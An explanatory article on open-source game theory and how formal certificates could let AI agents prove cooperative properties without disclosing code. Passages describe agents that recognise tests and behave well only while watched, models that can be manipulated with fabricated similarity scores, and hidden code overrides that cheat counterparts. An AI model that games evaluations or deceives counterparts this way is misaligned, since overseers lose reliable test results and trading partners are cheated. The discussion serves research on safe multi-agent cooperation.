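# Formal certificates instead of shared source code: how AI agents could prove enough about themselves to cooperate

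## Why agents would read each other's code, and why they might refuse

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code before they move. Its best-known result is that such programs can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that neither side will. This matters for software agents that bid, buy and negotiate on behalf of people and firms, because code determines their behaviour and other agents can inspect it. However, an agent that opens its code for inspection also reveals everything else the code contains. One proposed solution is a formal certificate, a piece of data that lets others check one stated property of how the agent decides while its code stays private. Because the certificate replaces reading the code, what it has to convey depends on what reading the code achieves.

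### The Prisoner's Dilemma and program games

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's sales agent. The two will never trade again, no court will hear a complaint, and each must choose its move without seeing the other's. The sales agent can ship goods of the agreed quality (cooperate, or C) or cheaper goods that look the same (defect, or D). The purchasing agent can pay the full price (C) or invent a complaint and hold back part of it (D). The payoffs below come from the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The first number in each cell goes to the purchasing agent and the second to the sales agent.

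| | Sales agent cooperates | Sales agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are usually written as T = 3 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 0 for mutual defection and S = −1 for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same problem. By defecting, the purchasing agent earns 3 instead of 2 if the sales agent cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the sales agent defects. Defecting therefore earns it more in both cases, even if the agents promised beforehand to cooperate, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs. The same is true for the sales agent, so both defect and earn 0, although each could have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

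In the program games of *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players don't choose moves directly. Each submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs from which neither player gains by switching to another program. Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann with the observation behind this idea, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program that can read the other player's program can therefore follow the rule "I will cooperate if you will", which two people acting at the same moment could only promise to follow.

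Tennenholtz proved that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate. More generally, he proved that program equilibria in any game can produce every combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can generate and that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can limit it. In the table above, the threat point is 0. Mutual defection also meets this condition, and two programs that defect without reading their input are in equilibrium. Readable code therefore makes mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't rule out mutual defection.

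### CliqueBot and its brittleness

The program behind Tennenholtz's first theorem compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces the idea back to Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

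The test compares the programs' wording, not their behaviour. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that changing a comment is enough to turn cooperation into defection, as is writing one program in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved texts would help a little, but somebody would have to work out, outside the program, which ones belong on it. Differing roles make the problem worse. Tennenholtz's general construction handles them by having all players submit the same text, which branches on the player's number, so a buyer and its supplier would have to run the same software.

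### DupocBot and the proof that closes a circle

A sturdier program would ask what the opponent does, whatever its code looks like. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse one under the name DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"; Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. It follows the plan of FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues studied without any limit on the length of proofs. DupocBot has such a limit, a number k, and works like this:

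1. It receives the opponent's source code.
2. It forms the hypothesis that the opponent, when it receives DupocBot's code, cooperates.
3. It goes through all strings of up to k characters and hands each one to a proof checker. The checker takes the opponent's code, the string and the hypothesis, and accepts only if the string is a valid formal proof of the hypothesis.
4. It cooperates if some string passes, and defects if none does.

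The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can encode statements about programs in any programming language. DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, because the hypothesis that the program will cooperate is false and has no proof. If the program always cooperates, a short proof exists, and DupocBot cooperates as long as k is large enough to allow a proof of that length.

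It is much harder to see what DupocBot does when it meets a copy of itself. It cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the original does. Any such proof would seem to need a proof about a proof about a proof, without end, which could not fit in k characters. Both searches would then end without a proof, and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% gave this answer.

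The answer is wrong because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. The theorem concerns a statement φ(k) that depends on a number k, and □ₖφ(k) means "φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters". If the formal system can prove that □ₖφ(k) implies φ(k) for every k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters for every k > k₂. The theorem does not give the value of k₂.

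Let φ(k) be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a proof of φ(k) with at most k characters exists, the search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, so φ(k) is true. The formal system can derive this implication from the code. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so a short enough proof of cooperation exists. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

The regress disappears because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, the two programs cooperate".

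- Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof and so can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this yields a proof that the programs cooperate.
- Programs that find a proof of cooperation do cooperate, by their code. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.
- But that is exactly what Ψ states, so the two steps above amount to a proof of Ψ.
- Since Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.

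Every step takes a finite number of characters, so k must be large enough to cover them all. Critch and colleagues assumed that the system can confirm one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system and proved a weaker bound for it, a polynomial of degree 16, which was enough.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to be copies. Barasz and colleagues apply it to two separate implementations of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Given the code, a proof of A makes B true and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The implementations may be in different programming languages and, within limits, may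 even rely on different formal systems. Critch extends the result to any two bounded programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates.

DupocBot also cannot be exploited, meaning no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. An opponent can earn 2 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, or −1 if it cooperates and DupocBot fails to find the proof, but never the 3 for defecting against a cooperator. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the two halves of this equilibrium argument feasibility (the pair does reach cooperation) and stability (neither agent gains by deviating).

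The default action matters a great deal. CupodBot, the mirror image, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It looks friendlier, but by the same theorem two copies of it defect against each other, because finding a proof of defection causes each copy to defect.

Other programs run the opponent's code instead of searching for a proof. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes one that sometimes cooperates without simulating and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that without a shared source of randomness, such programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

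Duclaux and colleagues examined how much DupocBot contributes when other programs are available. Using the payoffs above, they computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of them. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. With the eight programs, every population reached full cooperation; with a larger set of ten, 97.5% did. These figures depend on which programs are included, and eight toy programs are a small set.

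Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that mutual transparency of this kind "has yet to find practical applications". Language models have begun to make reading and writing such programs more practical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests how well they predict and classify the programs' strategies, and what equilibria they approach when they submit programs themselves. But an agent that can read code still needs a counterpart willing to show its own, and agents have good reasons to refuse.

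### What full disclosure costs

The most obvious loss is that a reader can copy what it reads. For an agent built on a language model, the text that determines its behaviour includes the model weights, the numbers produced by training, which may be the most valuable thing its developer owns. Developers commonly let outsiders query a model without showing them the weights. *Conditional Recall* (2025) finds the legal remedies weak. Patents require publication, after which competitors can design around them. Non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law are expensive and imperfectly enforced. The underlying problem is one of commitment. A party can promise before the disclosure not to exploit what it learns, but afterwards it has an incentive to do so, and nobody can take the information back.

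Code also contains information that matters in bargaining. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay up to 90 per unit and the supplier would accept 60. Two agents ignorant of each other's limits might settle near 75, but a sales agent that has read the purchasing agent's code can ask for 90 and wait. *Conditional Recall* relates this to what economists call hold-up, in which one side has already made an investment that only pays off in this relationship and the other side uses that to demand better terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sales agent only needs to know whether the purchasing agent pays honestly for good goods. The price limit has no bearing on that, but full disclosure reveals it anyway.

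Sharing code can also reveal weaknesses that other agents can exploit. Barasz and colleagues built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. The second test identifies opponents that punish nobody. Because PrudentBot reads its opponents' code, it can cooperate with its own copies and with FairBot but defect against a program that always cooperates, earning 3 and leaving the other with −1. A program that always defects would earn the same 3 against that opponent, but it would lose FairBot's cooperation.

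A program can also lose without having an obvious weakness. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. DupocBot does defect, but no proof of this fits into k characters. Certifying that a search has failed can take more characters than the search allowed. The purchasing agent's weaknesses would be more ordinary. Perhaps it accepts any delivery when its inspection service fails to respond within a minute, and a sales agent that has read the code could ship cheap goods when the service is slow.

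Sharing code may not be worth these losses, because the reader often cannot make use of it. Critch and colleagues stress that DupocBot rewards only legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that its bounded search can verify, so it does not reward cooperative opponents made of "spaghetti code". In the table above, a program that always cooperates but is too tangled to analyse would earn −1 against DupocBot. The simplest form of the search is also infeasible, because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what the result of DupocBot's search would be instead of running it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a cleverer search would let two copies of DUPOC reach cooperation on an ordinary home computer, but they list this as an open problem.

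No such conjecture exists for neural networks. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, t Napel and Müller) observes that the existing theory mostly assumes discrete or symbolic programs and fits modern learning systems poorly. A developer that published its model's weights would risk having them copied, and the other party would probably still be unable to prove anything useful about them.

Refusing to disclose anything does not solve the problem. DupocBot cannot prove a statement about a program it has not seen, so it defects, and two agents that withhold their code again receive a payoff of 0 each.

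### Showing less: the excerpt and the certificate

An agent can disclose less than everything in two ways. One is to show another agent an excerpt of its source code and hide the rest. The purchasing agent might show its payment routine, some forty lines that release the full price within five days after an inspection report records that the goods conform, and withhold the modules that set prices and choose suppliers. The sales agent can read and understand those forty lines, but it cannot see how the rest of the code uses them. A hidden module might, for example, call the routine only for orders below a certain amount.

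The other way is for the purchasing agent to publish a certificate instead of its code. The certificate consists of a short fingerprint of the whole program and a proof that, for every order and every inspection report that records conforming goods, the program with this fingerprint releases the full price within five days. The proof covers the hidden modules too, because it is about the whole program's behavior. The price limit stays private as long as the proof does not reveal it, which explains the later interest in zero-knowledge proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formally model such partial views by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

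A certificate here means data that a checking procedure accepts only if a stated claim about an agent's program holds, up to a known error and under known assumptions. Existing agent systems mostly issue other things under similar names: a certificate of identity ties the purchasing agent to its firm, a certificate of authority lets it spend up to some amount, and a signed receipt records that it paid for one order last week. All three can be genuine while the program cheats on the next order, because none of them describes how the program decides.

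The prover is the agent that produces a certificate, and the verifier is the agent that checks it. A certificate has four parts. The right-hand column below shows them in an existing example, the proofs that Duclaux and colleagues wrote in Lean. Lean is a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks mathematical proofs.

| Part | Purchasing agent | Duclaux and colleagues' result on DupocBot and CupodBot |
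|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** the exact formal statement about the program | For every order with a report of conforming goods, the program releases the full price within five days | For every k, DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates |
| **Evidence:** the data offered in support | A formal proof | A proof in Lean, within about 159,000 lines of code |
| **Checking procedure:** the test that accepts or rejects | A proof checker that the sales agent runs | The Lean kernel |
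| **Assumptions:** what must hold for acceptance to mean anything | The proof system is sound, the checker has no bugs, and the program with this fingerprint is the one that handles the order | Lean's three standard axioms, ten definitions and an existing library of formal logic |

Language models wrote most of the Lean code, but readers don't have to trust them because the kernel checks every step. A sales agent could accept evidence checked in the same way from a purchasing agent it has every reason to distrust. Having one agent supply the proof and the other check it also avoids DupocBot's slowest step, the search for a proof, because an agent that already has the proof can send it. Critch and colleagues remark that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if the search happened to start with the right string.

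An agent that relies on a certificate still has to trust the specification and the assumptions behind it, where a mistake does the most damage. If the purchasing agent's specification doesn't say who must write the inspection report, the agent can satisfy the specification and still cheat by writing the report itself.

Critch and colleagues sketch something close to a certificate for human institutions, called a "cooperative affidavit". Two organisations inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, attach the records and sign a statement that both will cooperate. Unlike a contract, the affidavit enforces nothing, so it works only if each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will. A certificate has the same limitation, since it doesn't change the payoffs and can only reveal a property that the program already has. But the affidavit assumes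 that each side has seen everything, and so does DupocBot, whose proof checker takes the opponent's full source code as its first input, so a certificate for private code has to replace the source code with something else.

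## What one agent must learn about another before it can cooperate safely

Most of the code that DupocBot reads has nothing to do with whether its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, where a program receives some information about another program but not its full code. They built their model to study collusion between AI systems, but it also provides a way to test excerpts and certificates, by asking whether an agent could change its move without changing anything the other agent sees.

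### Transparency maps

Suppose two players in a game each submit a program from a finite set Σ, which both players know. Instead of the other program's text, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program in Σ.

A transparency map determines this belief. If player 2 submits the program π, player 1's program receives the belief τ₁(π). The map τ₂ does the same in the other direction. Each program takes its belief as input and outputs a move. Equilibrium is defined as before, but a player who switches programs can now change the other program's move only by changing the belief that program receives.

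Suppose the purchasing agent runs one of four versions of its software, and only version 4 withholds money from honest suppliers. If the sales agent can see the version number, the map gives probability 1 to the actual version, which is full disclosure, written τ(π) = δ_π. If the sales agent sees nothing, the map is constant, so every version produces the same belief, say 1/4 for each. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing a move, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Between these extremes, the sales agent might see only whether the version number is odd or even. It could then trust versions 1 and 3, but it couldn't tell version 2 from version 4.

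Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium under every transparency map, just as they are under full disclosure.

### Deviations that the other agent cannot detect

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that makes a different move and looks the same from outside. More exactly, for every program π the player might submit, every belief μ that program might receive, and every move x, the set Σ must contain a replacement ρ such that:

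- the other player's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that nobody randomises.

1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium, and call the moves they make a₁ and a₂.
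2. Let x be the best move player 1 could make against a₂.
3. By assumption, player 1 has a replacement program that plays x and leaves player 2's belief as it was.
4. Player 2's program therefore receives the same input as before and plays a₂ again.
5. So player 1 could have had the payoff from x against a₂ just by switching. In equilibrium no switch pays, so a₁ must already be as good as x.
6. The same argument applies to player 2. Each move is a best response to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

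If two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves are also in equilibrium.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that can deviate undetectably each earn 0, however sophisticated their programs are. Both agents also defect if only the purchasing agent can deviate undetectably. Steps 1 to 5 use only player 1's deviations, so the purchasing agent still defects in every pure equilibrium. The sales agent would then earn −1 by cooperating and could get at least 0 by always defecting, so it defects too.

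Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to a principle that the economist Bengt Holmström established for employment contracts in 1979. An additional signal can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the employee did. Likewise, what a program observes about its opponent matters only if that information depends on how the opponent behaves. The theorem does not guarantee that agents without undetectable deviations will cooperate.

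### Why an excerpt usually fails

Duclaux and colleagues' theorem has a direct consequence for excerpts, though they do not draw it themselves. In a simplified example, a ten-line purchasing agent shows the sales agent its first five lines and hides the rest.

```
 1  # shown to the sales agent
 2  def choose_move(evidence):
 3      if supplier_cooperates(evidence):
 4          return "pay in full"
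 5      return "withhold"
 6  # hidden
 7  def act(order, evidence):
 8      if order.is_one_off:
 9          return "withhold"
10      return choose_move(evidence)
```

The program does use the visible function, which pays suppliers that cooperate. But the hidden function on line 7 runs first and withholds payment on every one-off order.

The firm can write anything below line 6. If it deletes lines 8 and 9, the agent pays cooperative suppliers. It can also change the hidden function to withhold on every order, so that the agent never pays in full, or to pay on every order, so that it always does. The sales agent sees the same five lines in every case, so its belief doesn't change. Both parts of the definition hold, and cooperation cannot be a pure equilibrium outcome. Showing more code, even 99% of the program, doesn't help the sales agent predict the move if the override could still be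 in the rest.

An excerpt is enough when nothing hidden can change the move. The firm would have to show `act`, the function that makes the final choice, and everything `act` relies on to decide, including the test on line 3. If that test stayed hidden, the firm could make it fail for every supplier. Other modules could stay private as long as they only supply values, such as a target price, that cannot affect the move. They must also be unable to rewrite the visible functions or send a payment order themselves. The firm could arrange this by running them in a separate process without access to the payment system, but the sales agent would need evidence of this too.

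An excerpt can also be enough when an agent would gain nothing by overriding it. If two agents only need to use the same invoice format, each does best by matching the other, so both using the agreed format is a Nash equilibrium and neither has a reason to hide a deviation. The difficulty arises only in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent gains by cheating a cooperative partner.

### What a certificate has to rule out

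Suppose the firm instead offers a certificate proving that its whole program pays in full, on every order, whenever the supplier meets a stated condition. The ten-line program above violates this specification on one-off orders, so a sound proof system contains no valid proof that the program meets it. The firm can still run that program, but it cannot provide this certificate for it.

In the model, the certificate divides Σ into programs with valid evidence and programs without it, and the sales agent's belief depends only on which group the actual program is in. The firm can change its pricing rules or its choice of suppliers while its program stays in the first group. The sales agent won't notice these changes, and in this game it doesn't need to, because the certificate only has to exclude changes that would let the firm profit at the supplier's expense.

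Suppose the sales agent cooperates if it accepts the certificate and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used so far, a certified purchasing agent that pays in full earns 2. If the firm switches to a program that withholds, it loses the certificate, the sales agent defects, and the firm earns 0. If the check accepts a false claim with probability ε, cheating earns 3ε on average, which is less than 2 as long as ε is below 2/3. With general payoffs, the limit is (R − P)/(T − P). The check can therefore be fairly unreliable and still deter cheating in this game, provided ε is the success rate of the best forgery the firm can produce. If the firm can try again after every rejection, even a small ε per attempt can add up to a large overall chance of success.

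A sound certificate can still fail in the same way as an excerpt if its claim is too narrow. For example, the firm could prove that the ten-line program's `choose_move` function pays every supplier that passes its test. But the program skips that function when it cheats, so the specification has to cover the program's final move.

The claim also can't require payment regardless of what the sales agent does. If the purchasing agent were certified to pay in every case, the sales agent could ship cheap goods and earn 3. The claim has to be conditional on the other agent's behaviour, which makes it much harder to word.

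### The experiment with eight programs

The theorem covers the case in which an agent learns nothing useful about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their eight-program experiment with partial transparency to see what happens with intermediate amounts of information. The eight programs are DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and four that simulate their opponent against one or more test programs. TitForTatBot, for instance, runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, then copies the opponent's move.

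Each program did not know its opponent, only a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. It applied its usual rule to every program on the list, added up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the sum reached a caution level α. At α = 0.5 it needed even odds, and at α = 1 it needed certainty. An opponent can now exploit DupocBot, because its proofs are still correct for the programs on its list, but its actual opponent may be one it would have rejected.

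The beliefs came from two kinds of signal, each based on a measure of distance between programs. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other, divided by the size of the larger one. With either measure, a candidate at distance d from the actual opponent received a probability proportional to exp(−d/T). Lowering the temperature T concentrated the belief on the nearest candidates.

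To compare the two kinds, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level t as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.48 the signal removes about 1.44 bits on average. They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the table gives the lowest level at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

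| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, but one with full cooperation exists at t = 0.48. More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Programs need less transparency with syntactic signals up to a caution level of 0.7, and less with behavioural signals at 0.8 and 0.9.

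Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the threshold, so Duclaux and colleagues again used replicator dynamics, a model in which higher-earning programs spread, to see which equilibrium a population would reach. At or above the threshold, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below it, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations kept cycling between CupodBot, DupocBot and two of the simulating programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

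As under full disclosure, the results depend on which programs are included, and even one program can matter. DupocTrollBot, one of the two programs added in the larger set of ten, cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so a program that always defects scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. When DupocBot started out rare, this was enough to keep a few populations near full defection for very long periods.

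The thresholds also depend on an unproved assumption. When DupocBot meets DBot or EBot, two simulating programs, the outcome depends on whether a proof that a search has failed fits within the length limit, which is an open question in logic. The table is based on the assumption that it doesn't fit. If it does, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency and populations still reach it, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low transparency levels and disappear before the upper range begins. Duclaux and colleagues make no claim about a threshold if the proof fits.

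### Why the thresholds do not apply to certificates

In the table, t measures how much a signal reveals about which program the opponent is. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what the opponent will do, and a signal can reveal much more about one than the other. The table therefore doesn't imply that an agent facing a partner with caution 0.8 should reveal about half of itself.

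Six of the eight programs cooperate with DupocBot when they can read its code. The other two, the program that always defects and one called OBot, defect. A certificate that established only whether the opponent was one of the six would remove about 0.81 of the 3 bits of uncertainty on the paper's measure, a transparency level of t = 0.27. DupocBot would not know which of the six it was facing, but it would know that its opponent would cooperate. In the experiment, programs that insisted on certainty cooperated fully only at t = 1.

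A signal can also reveal a lot but omit the one thing that matters. Suppose there are eight equally likely purchasing programs, two of which are identical except that one has a hidden override like the one on lines 8 and 9. A signal that narrows the eight down to these two removes 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, for a transparency level of 0.67, but the sales agent still has only even odds of being paid.

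The thresholds also depended partly on how the eight programs used their beliefs. Cooperation failed below the thresholds because the programs added up probabilities and compared the total with α. Every program is at distance zero from itself, so at any transparency above zero the actual opponent had the highest probability on the list. A program that responded only to the most likely candidate would have played as it does under full disclosure. No player had undetectable deviations at these levels either, because each of the eight programs produced a different belief.

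In the experiment's set of programs, partial information was enough for full cooperation at every caution level below 1, and agents that tolerated more doubt needed less information. How much a certificate must reveal depends on the game and the specification, so it cannot be determined from t alone.

### Similarity scores

An agent can also learn how similar its opponent is to itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, reduce everything that one agent sees of the other to a single number, the difference between their policies. (A policy here is a program that turns this number into a move.)

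In the main example, each player picks a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the observed difference between the players is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount δ to defect more often. This lowers its threshold and raises the observed difference by δ each, so its policy now cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ. Player 2 also observes the larger difference, so its policy cooperates with probability 1 − δ. Defecting raises player 1's payoff by 1, and losing player 2's cooperation lowers it by 3, so on average player 1 gains 2δ and loses 3δ. Player 1 is therefore worse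 off by δ, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove more generally that, with a suitable measure of difference, every outcome that gives each player more than its threat point is possible in equilibrium, just as it is when programs can read each other's full code. The measure needs only two values, 0 and 1. Each player submits a policy that plays its part of the agreed outcome when the difference is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. The difference is 0 only if both players have submitted these policies. If the measure always gives the same value, only the equilibria of the original game remain, as one would expect from the theorem on undetectable deviations.

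This is encouraging for certificates, since a certificate is also either accepted or rejected. One bit is enough if it changes whenever an agent switches to a program that cheats.

But computing a similarity score requires access to both policies, so the agents would need either a mediator they both trust with their code or a shared history that makes the similarity evident. A certificate concerns one program, and the verifier can check it without revealing its own code. Similarity is also only indirectly related to cooperation, since two programs that always defect are perfectly similar. And when agents do different jobs, such as purchasing and sales, it isn't obvious which of their differences should count.

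Neural networks can learn to use such scores with suitable pretraining. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. When the networks learned only by responding to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77.

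All these results assume that the score is true. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do with a similarity score that may be worthless in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar each was to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating.

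Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. In two conditions, it supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the scores as noise but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored scores of every kind and defected. Each setting had only ten decisions, and newer models may be more careful.

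When a model trusts a score based on coin tosses, every deviation by its opponent is undetectable, because nothing the opponent does affects the score. The opponent can therefore defect and collect the larger payoff. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, and advise against using signals that nobody can verify. Likewise, a model that cooperates because a message contains the word "certificate", without checking the certificate, is no safer than one that trusts a random score.

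### Black-box tests

The sales agent could also test the purchasing agent by sending it trial orders and recording what it does. This is called black-box testing, and developers and outside evaluators already examine AI systems this way. It needs no source code or proofs, and it works on neural networks. A single failed test refutes the claim that the agent always pays.

Passing every test shows much less. Duclaux and colleagues use black-box testing as an example of undetectable deviations, because a program can behave well on every input in the test set and do anything at all on the others. An order with just twenty yes-or-no features can take over a million forms, and 10,000 trials cover less than 1% of them. The ten-line program from earlier would pass any number of tests that used repeat orders.

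Random tests would work better if the sales agent drew its trial orders from the same distribution as real ones and the purchasing agent could not tell them apart. A program that cheats on one order in a hundred would then have about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests, while one that cheats on one order in a thousand would have about a 61% chance. The test results would amount to a certificate with a known error, but that error is large for rare forms of cheating, and the few orders affected may be the valuable ones.

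The condition is hard to meet because a trial order, unlike a real one, may lack real goods, a real payment or a counterparty that the purchasing agent can look up. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests remain informative about deployment only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. An agent that benefits from looking cooperative has a clear motive to behave well during the test and cheat afterwards.

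A property proof also covers the untested orders, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can recognise a test. However, it requires a formal statement of what the program should do for every possible order and supplier, including suppliers whose own behaviour depends on what this program does.

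## How to word a certificate of conditional cooperation

The purchasing agent's certificate has to guarantee payment to suppliers that cooperate but not to those that cheat. The two agents move at the same time, so the program must decide whether to pay before it can see the goods, based only on the supplier's message. The guarantee therefore can't be worded as "This program pays in full whenever the supplier ships good goods." A workable specification makes payment depend on something in the message, most obviously the supplier's own certificate.

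### Specification K

Let K be this statement about a program:

> This program plays C whenever its opponent presents a valid K-certificate.

A K-certificate is a certificate whose claim is K. C is again the cooperative move, so the purchasing agent and the sales agent can both hold K-certificates although they do different jobs and run different software. The simplest useful program that satisfies K has four lines:

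```
def play(key, fingerprint, evidence):
    if check(key, fingerprint, evidence):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The fingerprint identifies the opponent's program, and the evidence is the data the opponent offers to show that its program satisfies K. The function `check` is the checking procedure, and the key is a public value it needs.

The proof that this program satisfies K is short. It needs to show only that `check` always finishes and that the next line returns C whenever `check` accepts. A real purchasing agent is much larger, and most of the work would go into proving that no other part of it overrides these lines. The firm can do this without showing the code if it first makes a cryptographic commitment to the hidden program and then proves statements about it, which *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) calls "commit-then-prove".

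### Checking every deviation

Suppose both firms submit the four-line program with a valid certificate. Each check accepts, both programs play C, and each firm earns 2. The table shows what the purchasing firm could earn by submitting something else while the sales agent keeps its certified program. Its figures hold if the check never accepts a false claim, certificates arrive, and the program a certificate describes is the one that acts.

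| The purchasing firm submits | Sales agent plays | Purchasing agent plays | Purchasing firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different program that satisfies K, with a valid certificate | C | C | 2 |
| A program that satisfies K, without a valid certificate | D | C | −1 |
| A program that violates K | D | C or D | −1 or 0 |

In the first row, the new program has to play C because the sales agent has presented a valid K-certificate. In the second, the firm's program is honest but the firm has no proof of this, so it cooperates and gets nothing in return. In the third, no valid certificate exists because the claim is false. The firm never earns more than 2, and the same reasoning applies to the sales agent, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The argument uses only R > P > S, so it holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

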